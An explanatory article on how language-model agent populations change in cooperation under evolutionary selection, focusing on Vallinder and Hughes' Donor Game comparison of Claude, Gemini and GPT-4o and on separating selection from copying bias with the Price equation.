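# How Language Models Differ in Cooperation Under Simple Selection Pressure

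## What it means for a model to respond to selection for cooperation

Large language models, such as GPT, Claude and Gemini, are programs that learn from huge amounts of text to produce text in reply. An agent here is a game player whose decisions come from such a model or from a strategy that a model wrote. If people delegate more tasks to agents, agents acting for different users will meet, and those users' interests will sometimes conflict. To study how such agents would treat one another over time, researchers use a method from evolutionary biology. They put a population of agents into a simple game that rewards selfishness, let the better-scoring agents or strategies spread, and track cooperation over many generations.

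Vallinder and Hughes (2024), in *Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents*, saw cooperation grow over ten generations among copies of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but not reliably among copies of Gemini 1.5 Flash and not at all among copies of GPT-4o. Willis, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents*, let three newer models compete and found that the most widely copied model changed with the game and the size of the group. These findings shouldn't be reduced to a claim that one model is more cooperative than another, because the experiments don't all copy the same thing or report the same measure, and a model can look good in one and bad in another purely because of the design.

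### A game in which selfishness pays

A social dilemma is a game in which each player gains by being selfish, though all do better if all cooperate. The standard example is the Prisoner's Dilemma. Two players choose at the same moment, without consulting each other, whether to cooperate or defect. To cooperate is to accept a cost that benefits the other player; to defect is to keep the benefit and pay nothing. The usual payoffs are these, with the row player's points first:

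| | Other player cooperates | Other player defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **Defect** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

If the other player cooperates, defecting earns 5 points and cooperating earns 3. If the other player defects, defecting earns 1 and cooperating earns 0. Defecting earns more either way, so two players who both follow this reasoning get 1 point each, when they could have had 3 each by cooperating.

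The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997) explains that the argument depends only on the order of the four payoffs. Some authors also require that mutual cooperation give each player at least the average of 5 and 0. The payoffs here meet that requirement because 3 is more than 2.5, so two players who take turns exploiting each other do worse than two who cooperate.

All this concerns a single round. In the iterated version, the same two players play repeatedly, so each can use the current move to reward or punish the other's earlier moves. In the best-known strategy, Tit-for-Tat, a player cooperates in the first round and then copies the other player's previous move.

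### Evolution without genes

In *The Units of Selection*, Lewontin (1970) reduced Darwin's argument to three principles. Individuals differ, the differences affect how well they survive and reproduce, and offspring resemble their parents in this respect. A population in which all three hold will evolve. Vallinder and Hughes call these conditions variation, selection and transmission. Lewontin noted that the principles don't specify how inheritance works and that it can be cultural as well as genetic, so text passed from one prompt to another counts as inheritance.

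Experimenters have supplied these conditions in different ways. Vallinder and Hughes had each model write and rewrite strategies for a donation game. Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market*, had agents solve arithmetic problems for pay, with no social dilemma. Payne and Alloui-Cros (2025), in *Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models*, entered models in iterated Prisoner's Dilemma tournaments against classic hand-coded strategies. Willis, Du and colleagues (2025), in *Will Systems of LLM Agents Cooperate*, had models write strategies for the same game in advance.

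| Experiment | Variation | Transmission | Selection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vallinder and Hughes | Random sampling of the model's text | Newcomers read the survivors' strategies | The richer half survives |
| Pilgrim and colleagues | The model rewrites an agent's instructions | A replacement gets the rewritten instructions | Bankrupt agents leave; a top-five earner becomes the parent |
| Payne and Alloui-Cros | Different models and coded strategies | Exact copies | Higher scorers gain copies |
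| Willis and colleagues (two-player game) | Strategies written to different briefs | Exact copies of the brief | Higher scorers are likelier to be copied |

The random sampling in the first row depends on a setting called temperature. A language model assigns a probability to each possible next piece of text. At temperature zero it always picks the most likely one, and at higher settings it sometimes picks less likely ones. Vallinder and Hughes used 0.8, so twelve agents with nearly the same prompt could begin with twelve different strategies.

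A population can respond to selection even if no agent in it is told about selection or adapts to it. Pilgrim and colleagues never told their agents how the market paid, and gave them no feedback or memory. Over 25 rounds, average accuracy still rose from 37% to 94% in a market that fined wrong answers, and fell from 37% to 10% in a market that charged for output length. Vallinder and Hughes, by contrast, told every agent to maximise its resources and said that the best-performing half would survive. A model can use that information when it writes a strategy, so a change in their populations may come partly from selection and partly from how the model interprets the rules.

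### What the model does in the experiment

In the donation experiment, the model decides each donation, but the design is distinctive because the model also rewrites the strategies that the next generation inherits. Each new agent receives the survivors' strategies and final scores, with an instruction to modify this advice into its own strategy. If a model tends to raise donations slightly or add cautious exceptions when it edits a strategy, the next generation inherits those changes, and small edits can add up over ten generations.

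In Payne and Alloui-Cros's tournament, the model was given the payoffs, the chance that the match would end and the moves so far before every move, and it replied with a short justification and a choice. After each phase, successful models got more copies in the population. All copies of a model used the same prompt. They adjusted to their opponents within a match but kept no memory of earlier matches. Selection in this design can therefore increase the number of Gemini agents, but it can't make any of them more generous.

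In the 2025 experiment by Willis and colleagues, the models produced all the strategies before any evolution began. The researchers asked GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet for strategies with an aggressive, cooperative or neutral attitude, 25 of each for every style of prompt, and GPT-4o then turned them into code. The simulation ran only this code. Each player inherited an attitude and, for each match, drew a strategy at random from the set with that attitude. The 2026 follow-up also fixed its strategies in advance, and its simulated users copied one another's choice of model and attitude.

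Only the rewriting design, then, lets a model shape what each generation inherits from the last. A model that writes the library also has a large influence, since selection can only work with what the library contains, but it has that influence only once. A report that "cooperation rose under selection" can therefore mean different things. If models rewrite the strategies, it can mean that the strategies themselves became more generous. If the players or the library are fixed, no strategy has changed, and cooperation rose because cooperative types replaced less cooperative ones or because the same types now meet partners who bring out more cooperation in them.

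### Starting level, response and end state

Three quantities are easy to run together here: how cooperative a population is before selection has acted, how far it moves under selection, and where it ends up. Take two imaginary models and measure the share of cooperative moves in the first and last generations:

| | First generation | Last generation | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 70% | 75% | +5 points |
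| Model B | 30% | 60% | +30 points |

Model A starts and ends higher than Model B, so it would rank first both on a leaderboard of final scores and in a test that played the game once with no selection. Only the last column shows that Model B responds to selection six times as much as Model A.

Which column matters depends on how the model will be used. Someone about to deploy many identical agents for a week probably wants the first column. If users keep replacing poor performers with variants of good ones, the change is more informative, but it still isn't sufficient, because B might have levelled off at 60% or still been climbing when the experiment stopped.

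The change column also has problems. A had only 30 points left to gain and B had 70, so a raw difference favours models that start low. Dividing each gain by the room available gives 17% for A and 43% for B, which keeps the order. But a third model that went from 96% to 99% would have closed 75% of its gap by gaining three points, and it's hard to believe that this makes it the most responsive of the three. The change may also have causes other than selection. If a model's rewrites drift towards generosity whoever the parents are, B's population could have gained many of its 30 points in a neutral condition, a control run that picks survivors and parents at random.

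### Which way selection pushes

Selection favors strategies with higher payoffs, and in a social dilemma the selfish move has the higher payoff. Suppose that in a large population some players always cooperate, the rest always defect, and everyone meets partners at random for one round of the Prisoner's Dilemma. Let x be the share of cooperators. A cooperator earns 3 from each cooperator it meets and 0 from each defector, or 3x on average. A defector earns 5 from each cooperator and 1 from each defector, or 5x + (1 − x) = 1 + 4x on average. The defector's average is always higher, by 1 + x. With 90% cooperators the averages are 2.7 and 4.6, and with 10% they are 0.3 and 1.4. Defectors therefore spread until no cooperators are left, and everyone then earns 1 instead of the 3 they would earn if all cooperated.

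Taylor and Nowak state this as a general result for populations in which everybody is equally likely to meet everybody, and they list five mechanisms that can reverse it. Direct and indirect reciprocity matter most for language models. Direct reciprocity works through repeated meetings between the same players. Indirect reciprocity works through reputation, with players helping those who are known to have helped others. The other three are selection among relatives, selection among groups, and networks in which players meet only their neighbours. *Banking on cooperation* explains that such mechanisms require cooperators to interact with other cooperators more often than defectors do, so that the benefits go mostly to those who provide them.

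Conditional strategies can favor cooperation even when partners meet at random. If each match lasts ten rounds and Tit-for-Tat players replace the unconditional cooperators, two Tit-for-Tat players earn 30 points each. Against a constant defector, Tit-for-Tat loses the first round and then defects as well, so it earns 9 points and the defector earns 14. Two defectors earn 10 each. If x is the share of Tit-for-Tat players, they average 9 + 21x and the defectors average 10 + 4x, so Tit-for-Tat is ahead when x exceeds 1/17, or about 6%. Tit-for-Tat never outscores a defector in a match between them, but it can have the higher average because it does well against other Tit-for-Tat players and stops cooperating with defectors after one round, which holds each defector to 14 points instead of the 50 it would earn against an unconditional cooperator.

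Both populations play the same ten-round game under the same copying rule, but selection eliminates cooperation in one and, if Tit-for-Tat starts above the threshold, spreads it in the other. Because of this threshold, the starting level can determine the end state. Vallinder and Hughes suspect a similar effect in their own data, where the two Claude runs that failed began with average donations of 44% and 47% and the three that succeeded began at 50% or more. However, five runs are few for such a claim, and the gap is narrow.

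Once the defectors are gone, unconditional cooperators earn exactly as much as Tit-for-Tat players, so selection favors neither. The unconditional cooperators may then multiply by chance, which gives a returning defector many players to exploit. Cooperation based on reputation has the same weakness, because people who help everybody free-ride on those who take the trouble to refuse defectors.

When a language model writes the strategies, it also influences which ones selection favors. In payoffs that Willis and colleagues measured in 2025, GPT-4o's aggressive strategies earned 2.09 points a round against its cooperative ones, which earned 1.55. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's aggressive strategies earned only 1.42 against its cooperative ones, which earned 1.41. For both models, cooperative strategies earned about 3 among themselves, while aggressive strategies earned 1.81 against each other for GPT-4o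 and 1.56 for Claude. Assuming a large population with random meetings, these figures imply that cooperative players earn more than aggressive ones once they make up about 22% of GPT-4o's population, but only about 9% of Claude's. Because the same model wrote both sides of each match-up, Claude's lower threshold may reflect cooperative strategies that retaliate well or aggressive strategies that exploit badly.

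Whether selection favours cooperation also seems to depend on how easy a cooperative strategy is to write down. In *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games* (2025), where agents submit programs instead of single moves, selection favoured agents with a cooperative objective in the iterated Prisoner's Dilemma, but plain payoff-maximisers in the Coin Game, which involves movement through space. The suggested explanation is that Tit-for-Tat takes very little code, while a rule for reciprocating in space and time is hard to program.

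The designers of an experiment can also build the mechanism into the rules. In *CoopEval* (2026), populations of mixed models shifted towards the better performers while mechanisms such as contracts were in place, and cooperative outcomes rose to between 90% and 100%. That result reflects both the models and the mechanisms. Vallinder and Hughes gave their agents much less help. A donor saw what the recipient had given in its latest turn as donor, what the receiver of that gift had given one round earlier, and so on for at most three rounds back. The model had to find its own rule for using this information. In each model's best run, the same survival rule favoured increasingly generous agents in six generations for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and in two for GPT-4o. This compares only one run per model, chosen for its high final score, but the difference is in the direction the theory would predict.

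## The Donor Game experiment: three models over ten generations

In December 2024, Vallinder and Hughes published what seems to be the first comparison of language models under this kind of selection. They tested Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash and OpenAI's GPT-4o. Newer models have since replaced all three. Their main finding, based on five runs per model, was that only Claude's populations became more cooperative on average. These runs support the claim that the models began with different levels of generosity much better than the claim that they respond differently to selection.

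### How one run works

Twelve agents, all running on the same model, start with 10 units each of an unnamed resource. In every round, the experiment pairs them at random, with one agent in each pair as the donor and the other as the recipient. The donor decides how much to give up, and the recipient receives twice that amount. Agents switch roles every round, so each donates six times in a 12-round game. They don't know how many rounds the game lasts.

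This is a social dilemma because an agent that never gives keeps all its units and still receives what others give, but if no agent gives, they all finish with the 10 units they started with.

The model acts for each agent at two points. Before the first game, the agent receives the rules, reasons step by step about what would succeed, and writes a one-sentence strategy. Then, each time the agent is a donor, it receives that strategy again, along with its own and the recipient's resources and a short record of past behaviour, which Vallinder and Hughes call a trace. It reasons briefly and chooses how much to give.

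In one example, a donor with 74 units meets a recipient with 56 units in round 4. The trace shows that the recipient gave 60% of its resources to a second agent in round 3. The second agent had given 50% to a third in round 2, and the third had given 50% to a fourth in round 1. The donor learns nothing else about the recipient's history. A complete record would be a better guide to reputation, but the models couldn't use that much data in informal trials.

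At the end of each generation, the six richest agents survive and six new agents join them, with strategies adapted from those of the survivors. All twelve then play again, starting with 10 units each. A run lasts ten generations. Each run cost $10.21 with Claude, $6.90 with GPT-4o and $0.09 with Gemini, and the fifteen main runs cost about $86.

### How donations turn into scores

Vallinder and Hughes measure cooperation by the average resources that agents hold after the final round. The highest possible average is 30,720 units, reached if every donor always gives everything. In round 1, each donor gives all 10 of its units, and its recipient gets 20 and holds 30. In round 2, each agent with 30 units gives them all to an agent with nothing, who then holds 60. The amount doubles in each of the 11 rounds after the first, so the six final recipients hold 30 × 2¹¹ = 61,440 units each. The six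 final donors hold nothing, so the average across all 12 agents is 30,720.

When every agent gives the same share, those who receive in the last round finish ahead of those who donate. If selection used a single game, the six last recipients in this perfectly generous population would survive and the other six would be eliminated, although all twelve behaved identically. Each generation therefore plays the game twice, with resources and traces reset in between, and each agent is a final recipient once. Survival depends on the average of the two scores.

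Because resources compound, the score is a badly stretched measure of generosity. Suppose that every donor always gives a share *d* of what it has. Let R be the amount each recipient holds after a given round and D the amount each donor holds. After the next round, the new recipients hold D + 2*d*R and the new donors hold (1 − *d*)R. Starting from 10 units each and repeating this for 12 rounds gives these averages:

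| Share that every donor gives | Average final resources |
|---|---|
| 0% | 10 |
| 20% | 37 |
| 50% | 394 |
| 80% | 5,413 |
| 100% | 30,720 |

Raising the share donated from 50% to 80% multiplies the score by almost 14, although donors are only 1.6 times as generous. In The Cognitive Revolution's *Claude Cooperates! Exploring Cultural Evolution in LLM Societies*, a podcast interview with both researchers, the host put the final scores at 3,000 to 5,000 units for Claude, a couple of hundred for Gemini and roughly zero for GPT-4o. If all donors gave a constant share, Claude's scores would correspond to giving about 75%, and Gemini's to a little over 40%. GPT-4o's scores, which stayed at or below about 40 units, would correspond to about 20% or less. These differences in generosity are still large, but much smaller than the differences in scores.

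### Why a donor needs to know about the recipient's partner

The design is meant to exclude direct reciprocity, so cooperation has to rest on indirect reciprocity. In the standard model of indirect reciprocity, which *How large language models judge and influence human cooperation* (2025) also uses, a donor can pay a cost *c* to give the recipient a larger benefit *b*. Everyone else watches and labels the donor good or bad. A strategy consists of the probability of helping a recipient labeled good and the probability of helping one labeled bad. In the experiment by Vallinder and Hughes, the benefit is twice the cost, but agents can give any amount and nobody assigns labels. Each agent sees raw percentages and has to judge them for itself.

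The simplest way to judge an agent is to call it good if it gave and bad if it didn't. This rule fails when somebody refuses to help a defector. Suppose Ben never gives anything, and Ann therefore gives him nothing. In the next round, Carla is the donor and Ann is the recipient. If Carla knows only Ann's last donation, Ann looks like Ben, and Carla will refuse her too. Ann can foresee this, so she has a reason to give to Ben, and then nobody punishes defectors.

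Second-order information solves this problem. If Carla also knows what Ben did before he met Ann, she can recognise Ann's refusal as justified and reward her for it. She can also notice when somebody was generous to a known defector. Vallinder told The Cognitive Revolution that a stable rule has to cooperate with those who helped cooperators and refuse those who helped defectors. The refusals keep unconditional cooperators from spreading. The second step of the trace gives agents the information they need for such a rule, but they still have to write a strategy that uses it correctly.

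### What changed over ten generations

Hughes, who works at Google DeepMind, told The Cognitive Revolution that he had half expected the models to behave alike, since their developers compete on much the same benchmarks. They didn't:

| | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Gemini 1.5 Flash | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final resources over ten generations | Rise on average | No reliable trend | Fall slightly in all five runs |
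| Change in donations per generation, best run only | +4.35% | +1.23% | −1.65% |
| Opening donation in the printed strategies, generation 1 | 40% | No numbers | About 20% |
| Opening donation in the printed strategies, generation 10 | 55% to 62% | No numbers | 1% to 6% |

In several Gemini runs, average resources rose for a while and then fell in what Vallinder and Hughes call a "cooperation crash". GPT-4o's average fell very little in absolute terms because it was already close to the minimum. Without punishment, the average can't drop below the 10 units that everyone starts with.

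The changes per generation come only from each model's best run, so Claude's +4.35% doesn't reflect the runs that failed. For GPT-4o, using the best run makes the result more convincing, since donations fell even there. It also isn't clear whether these figures are percentage points or relative changes. Over the nine steps from generation 1 to generation 10, Claude's donations would rise by 39 percentage points or by 47% of their starting value. A population that began at 50% would end at 89% in the first case and at about 73% in the second.

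The strategies show how this happened. One agent in Claude's first generation opened with 40% and afterwards gave the average of the three donations in the trace, with a minimum of 10% and a maximum of 70%. If all twelve agents followed this strategy, they would give 40% in every round. An agent from the tenth generation opened with 62%. It then took a weighted average, with 76% of the weight on the recipient's last donation, 19% on that of the recipient's partner and 5% on the one before that, and added 19 percentage points. A group following this strategy would increase its donations to the maximum of 89% within a few rounds.

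GPT-4o's strategies also became more complicated, but less generous. A first-generation agent opened with 20%, then gave more to recipients who had donated over 50% and less to those who had donated under 50%. A tenth-generation agent opened with 6%. It would add 7 points if anyone in the trace had given more than 50%, but it capped its own donations at 42%. In a group of such agents, nobody could give enough to trigger the increase, so they would all stay at 6%. Gemini's strategies changed the least. The first donation was "moderate" in both generations, with no amount specified.

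### Did Claude learn to punish fairly?

The tenth-generation Claude strategy also shows how its author handled second-order information. Ignore its small adjustments for chance and for the number of rounds played, and suppose that most agents give 89%. A recipient who gave nothing last time gets 25%. This is a real penalty, but it creates the problem that Ann faced, because whoever imposes the penalty now has a donation of 25% on record. The next donor, following the same strategy, would respond to different histories as follows:

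| What the recipient did last time | What the next donor gives |
|---|---|
| Gave 89% to an agent who had given nothing | 89% |
| Gave 25% to an agent who had given 89% | 59% |
| Gave 25% to an agent who had given nothing | 42% |

Under this strategy, the agent who rewards a defector does best, and the agent who punishes one does worse than an agent who was stingy to a generous partner. A fair rule would produce nearly the opposite order. This happens because the strategy adds the partner's generosity to the recipient's credit, when it should use the partner's behaviour to interpret what the recipient did. The strategy came from one randomly selected agent, and others weighted the trace differently. However, it fits the preliminary tests Hughes described to The Cognitive Revolution, in which Claude seemed to punish agents equally whether they had refused to help a defector or had simply defected.

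When Vallinder and Hughes cut the trace from three steps to one, cooperation grew less in Claude populations, and Gemini's weak gains disappeared. They suggest that longer traces might let agents follow more sophisticated norms, or might just reveal more about how generous the population is. The preliminary tests point to the second explanation. A donor that matches the generosity it sees can estimate it better from a longer trace, even if the donor has no concept of justified punishment.

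### Costly punishment and other changes to the rules

In experiments with people, cooperation often improves when players can pay to punish one another. Vallinder and Hughes added this option by letting a donor spend *x* units to remove 2*x* units from the recipient. Each unit spent destroys three units in total, so frequent punishment can leave a population poorer than if nobody had cooperated.

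Gemini's agents punished in 14.29% of encounters, and their resources fell sharply. Some of their runs had reached several hundred units without punishment, but with it they stayed in the tens. GPT-4o's agents punished in 1.65% of encounters, with little effect on the outcome. Claude's agents punished in only 0.06%, yet more of their runs improved substantially than when punishment was unavailable.

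Vallinder and Hughes conclude that Claude can use punishment to raise cooperation further, which is hard to reconcile with how rarely Claude punished. Each run had 1,440 encounters (six pairs playing 12 rounds, twice in each of ten generations), so five runs had 7,200. If the percentages cover all of these, Claude's agents punished about four times, GPT-4o's about 120 times and Gemini's about 1,000 times. The threat of punishment may still have had an effect, since the prompt warned agents that others could punish them too, and this could have changed the strategies they wrote. But Claude's scores vary so much from run to run that five new runs might have scored higher even without punishment. The finding that punishment hurt Gemini is easier to believe, because its agents punished often enough to destroy a lot of resources.

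Changing the value of a gift made less difference. When recipients received 1.5 or 3 times the donation instead of twice, cooperation still grew for Claude, changed little for Gemini and fell for GPT-4o. Only the direction of these trends is comparable across versions, because the highest possible average score is about 1,080 units with a multiplier of 1.5 and about 3.5 million with a multiplier of 3.

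### How far five runs can take the comparison

Cooperation grew in three of Claude's five runs and failed in the other two. Because resources compound, the successful runs dominate the mean, which can be far from the result of any single run. For example, if three runs ended at 5,000 units and two at 200, the mean would be 3,080. Vallinder and Hughes write in their discussion that Claude "reliably generates cooperative communities", but three successes in five runs is too few to call reliable.

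If each run is scored as a success or a failure, Claude has three successes in five runs and GPT-4o has none in five. This difference is not statistically significant at the usual 0.05 threshold. If the choice of model made no difference and three of the ten runs were going to succeed anyway, all three would be Claude's in 10 of the 120 possible combinations, a probability of about 0.083. Counting the equally lopsided result in GPT-4o's favour doubles this to about 0.17, which is the p-value from a two-sided Fisher's exact test. The comparison with Gemini gives the same figure if none of its five runs counts as a success.

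This calculation understates the evidence because it ignores how large the differences were. The starting levels give clearer evidence. Claude's first generations donated between 44% and 54% on average. GPT-4o's populations never scored much above 40 units, which suggests that they gave about 20% or less throughout. These figures imply that all five Claude runs started above all five GPT-4o runs. If the models did not differ, the chance of such a complete separation in either direction would be 2 in 252, or about 0.008. We can therefore be fairly confident that Claude was more generous from the start under this prompt. The successes and failures are more relevant to whether it also responds better to selection.

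Vallinder and Hughes suspect there is a threshold of starting generosity below which a population can't become cooperative. Such a threshold would connect the two questions. The three successful runs began at 50%, 53% and 54%, and both failures began lower. But if starting generosity were unrelated to success, the three most generous starts would still be the three successes one time in ten. Vallinder and Hughes also proposed the threshold after seeing these five runs, so the same runs can't confirm it.

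In the best runs, Claude's initial donations weren't much higher than Gemini's, yet Gemini achieved only weak growth. If there is a threshold, it probably differs between models, since it would depend on how the agents respond to generosity. A direct test would fix the first generation's strategies at different levels of generosity and measure how much cooperation grows in each population. Comparing runs that happen to start high or low wouldn't isolate the effect of initial generosity, because the strategies behind a high start may also have contained better rules for responding to others.

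The supplement adds ten more Claude runs with the same settings. Vallinder and Hughes plot these runs but don't say how many succeeded or list the first-generation donations, which would have allowed an independent check of the threshold. They also didn't add matching runs for the other models, although ten more Gemini runs would have cost 90 cents. If Claude's success rate of 60% held over all fifteen runs, the p-value from Fisher's exact test would fall to about 0.04 (9 of 15 against 0 of 5). The number of runs a benchmark needs depends on the differences it has to detect, but five is clearly too few for outcomes this variable.

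### Three explanations for Claude's growth

Vallinder and Hughes consider three reasons why cooperation grew among Claude's agents, and they examine each using the best run of each model.

The data support the claim that Claude is more generous at the start. One explanation is that this generosity carries through every later round. But a high starting level can't by itself explain why donations kept rising for ten generations. If agents matched one another's donations exactly, donations would stay at their starting level, as the first-generation Claude strategy shows.

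Another possible explanation is that Claude's agents are better at withholding donations from free-riders, so generous agents are more likely to survive. Vallinder and Hughes compare the donations of survivors with those of the agents who dropped out, and they describe the effect as quite weak. Generous agents did better in six of the nine rounds of selection in the Claude run, but chance alone would produce six or more such results about a quarter of the time. Chance may be the wrong baseline, though, because stingier agents should win nearly every time if nobody punishes selfishness. Even an equal contest would therefore suggest that Claude's agents were penalising free-riders to some extent. In their shorter 2025 conference version, Vallinder and Hughes report that more generous Claude agents were more likely to survive, but they don't repeat that the effect was weak.

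The remaining explanation is mutation bias, in which rewriting the strategies itself pushes donations up or down. Claude's newcomers were often more generous than the survivors whose strategies they had read, while GPT-4o's were often less so. Vallinder and Hughes call this evidence anecdotal and say that a proper test would place new agents in a fixed background population. They didn't run that test, but Pilgrim and colleagues added a neutral condition to their own market experiment to address this omission.

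All three explanations could be true of the same run. For example, a newcomer that adds 19 points to whatever it sees contributes to a mutation bias when it writes that rule, raises everyone else's donations when it plays, and may survive because others reward it. The published results can't separate these effects.

### Follow-up tests and the search for repeats

In The Cognitive Revolution, Vallinder described several tests that he hadn't run systematically. When he told the models outright to cooperate, they did. Gentler hints, such as a reminder that others would return cooperation later, had surprisingly little effect on GPT-4o. He also gave agents personalities, scoring each from 1 to 7 on psychology's "Big Five" traits. When he gave every GPT-4o agent the same personality, one he thought would favour cooperation, they cooperated far more.

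But GPT-4o's cooperation did not grow from one generation to the next in any of these tests, and Vallinder thought the same was true of Gemini. This is probably the best indication that the models differed in more than their starting levels. A prompt could raise GPT-4o's cooperation considerably without producing the upward trend that Claude showed in its successful runs. This inference is uncertain, because a population that already cooperates as much as it can has no room to improve, and Vallinder gave no figures.

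He also tried one mixed population, with four agents from each model in the first generation and two newcomers from each model in every later one. It scored only slightly higher than GPT-4o alone and declined a little over time. He thinks GPT-4o's agents did well at first by exploiting the others, and that the others then adjusted their strategies and gave less. He expected one or two GPT-4o agents in an established Claude population to fare worse, because the Claude agents would stop giving to them, but he hadn't tested this. If he is right, Claude's cooperation depends on how many of its partners are also Claude, which can't be measured in a population of identical models.

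Vallinder and Hughes acknowledge most of the limits of their design. Each population ran on a single model, whereas real agents will meet agents built on other models. Generations had sharp boundaries, but people adopt new models gradually. They used only one game, which might appear more often in one model's training data than in another's, and they didn't search widely for prompts that suit each model. They claim only to have refuted the idea that all language models can evolve human-like cooperation. They also note that cooperation isn't always desirable, since agents acting for competing firms could cooperate to fix prices.

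As of October 2026, nobody seems to have published a repeat of this game with models from 2025 or 2026. The closest is a GitHub project, *cultural_evolution*, in which CakeCrusher rebuilt the game with OpenAI's software and posted charts from one run with the original settings. Because there was only one run and the project's description doesn't name the model, the result can't confirm or contradict the original comparison.

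Researchers have tested newer models in related games. Zúñiga Bolívar (2026) ran four models released in 2025 and 2026, including Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4 Mini, but used the Prisoner's Dilemma design of Willis and colleagues. The reputation game in *Talk, Judge, Cooperate* (2026) is closer to the Donor Game. Five agents change partners after every round, and both members of a pair decide at the same time whether to help each other. In one example, an agent running on DeepSeek-V3.1 reasoned that defecting would gain it 1 point immediately but that a bad reputation could lose it 5 points in each later round, so it chose to cooperate. Indirect reciprocity needs this kind of reasoning, but one example doesn't show how often the model reasons this way or whether cooperation would grow under selection. *CoopEval* tests reputation systems among other mechanisms on recent models, and contracts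 and third-party mediators were the most effective at producing cooperation.

Hughes hoped somebody would run the original game on models that reason at length before they answer, to see whether these models can tell justified punishment from unjustified. The code is public, and he said trying another model takes little more than changing the access key.

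## Telling selection apart from bias in how strategies are copied

Donations in the Donor Game could rise even if the surviving agents were chosen at random, provided that newcomers wrote strategies slightly more generous than the ones they had read. Vallinder and Hughes list this mutation bias as one of three explanations for the growth in Claude's donations, but they leave it out of the shorter conference version of their paper.

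Distinguishing selection from mutation bias matters because they would have different effects outside the experiment. If a population became generous because generous strategies scored higher, it should become stingier once the payoffs stopped favoring them, but a model that tends to edit strategies towards generosity would keep doing so even where generous strategies lose.

### The Price equation

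George Price, a chemist and science journalist who turned to evolutionary theory, published an equation in 1970 that separates the two causes. Gardner (2020), in *Price's equation made clear*, derives it from little more than the definition of an average. The change in a population's average trait equals the covariance of fitness and the trait, divided by average fitness, plus the average change between parents and offspring, with each parent counted in proportion to its fitness:

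Δz̄ = Cov(W, z) / W̄ + E(W Δz) / W̄

Here z is an individual's trait, such as the percentage it donates, and W is its fitness, the number of offspring it has in the next generation. Δz is the average trait of its offspring minus its own trait. The bars and the E are both averages over the parents' generation. The covariance is E(Wz) − W̄z̄, which is positive when individuals with more of the trait leave more offspring.

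To derive the Price equation, suppose an individual with trait z has W offspring whose average trait is z + Δz. The mean trait of the next generation is then E(W(z + Δz)) / W̄, which splits into E(Wz) / W̄ and E(W Δz) / W̄. Subtracting the old mean z̄ from the first part leaves the selection term, Cov(W, z) / W̄. The second part is the transmission term. The derivation does not involve genes, and *Studying Language Change Using Price Equation and Pólya-urn Dynamics* notes that the equation covers any mode of transmission, including learning and culture.

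In an invented example, twelve agents donate 50% on average. The six richest survive. They donated 52% on average, and the six who dropped out donated 48%. Six newcomers then join and donate 58%, while the survivors continue to donate 52%, so the new average is 55%.

To apply the equation, we need to count offspring. *Multiscale selection in spatially structured populations* counts an individual that survives as one of its own offspring. Each survivor then has two offspring, itself and one newcomer, and each of the others has none, so average fitness is 1. Half the agents have a fitness of 2 and donate 52% on average, which makes E(Wz) equal to 52 and the selection term 52 − 50 = 2. The survivors' offspring average 55%, so the transmission term is 55 − 52 = 3. The right-hand column below changes only the newcomers:

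| | Newcomers donate 58% | Newcomers donate 46% |
|---|---|---|
| Old average | 50% | 50% |
| Average among survivors | 52% | 52% |
| New average | 55% | 49% |
| Change from selection | +2 points | +2 points |
| Change from copying | +3 points | −3 points |
| Total change | +5 points | −1 point |

Selection favoured the generous equally in both populations, though somebody who saw only the averages would think it favoured generosity in one and selfishness in the other.

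In the Donor Game, newcomers read the strategies of all six survivors, so they have no single parent. Counting each newcomer as one sixth of an offspring for every survivor gives the same totals. Vallinder and Hughes charted every agent's average donation in the best run for each of the three models, so the same calculation can be done for those runs. Since half the population survives each generation, the selection term is half the gap in average donation between the survivors and the eliminated agents.

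### What the equation leaves open

The Price equation is an identity, so it is true by definition and predicts nothing. Some critics have compared it to a footballer saying his team will win by scoring more goals than its opponents. Gardner accepts that it is an identity but defends it as a general definition of selection. The equation can therefore describe how Claude's donations rose over ten generations, but it can't predict whether they would have kept rising in the eleventh.

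It also doesn't separate selection from luck. Suppose donations in the example have a standard deviation of 10 points. If the six survivors were picked at random, their average donation would differ from the population's with a standard error of about 2.9 points. A selection term of 2 points in a single generation is therefore no evidence that generosity helped agents survive. An average of 2 points over nine rounds of selection would be more convincing, because its standard error is only about 1 point.

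A harder problem is that donations depend on partners. In the example the survivors kept donating 52%, but agents who reward generosity would probably donate more once generous newcomers arrived. If the survivors went up to 55%, the new average would be 56.5% and the transmission term would grow from 3 to 4.5 points, even though the survivors' strategies had not changed. The transmission term therefore combines mutation bias with every change in behaviour that comes from meeting different partners.

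A flat average can also be misleading. *Natural selection. III. Selection versus transmission and the levels of selection* (2011) describes how selection and transmission can push in opposite directions until they balance. Gemini showed no reliable trend in the Donor Game. This could be because there was neither a response to selection nor a mutation bias, but the result fits equally well if selection favoured generosity and rewriting undid the gain.

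Finally, selection can act only if agents differ in the trait. Gardner rewrites the selection term as the variance of the trait multiplied by the slope of a straight line fitted to fitness against the trait. If all twelve agents donate the same percentage, the variance and the selection term are both zero, however much generosity would have increased fitness. A model that writes twelve nearly identical strategies would therefore look unresponsive to selection even if its agents rewarded generosity.

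### A market with a neutral condition

A neutral condition addresses the problem more directly. In October 2026, Pilgrim and colleagues built one into their arithmetic market.

Each run had twenty agents and lasted 25 rounds. All the agents used Claude Sonnet 4.6 and differed only in their system prompt, the standing instructions that a model receives ahead of a user's message. In every round, all twenty had to solve the same problem, such as (60494 × 65125) − (15306 × 43936). They started with 1,000 units of currency and earned 100 for any answer, right or wrong. The two markets then charged for different things:

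- In the accuracy market, a wrong answer cost 500 units, and the length of the answer didn't matter.
- In the token market, every token of output (a token is a short piece of text, often part of a word) cost 1 unit, and wrong answers cost nothing.

An agent with a negative balance went bankrupt and left. To replace it, Pilgrim and colleagues picked one of the five most profitable survivors at random and had Sonnet 4.6 rewrite that agent's prompt "with variation". The rewriting instruction mentioned neither the market nor arithmetic, so Sonnet had as little information about the incentives as the agents did.

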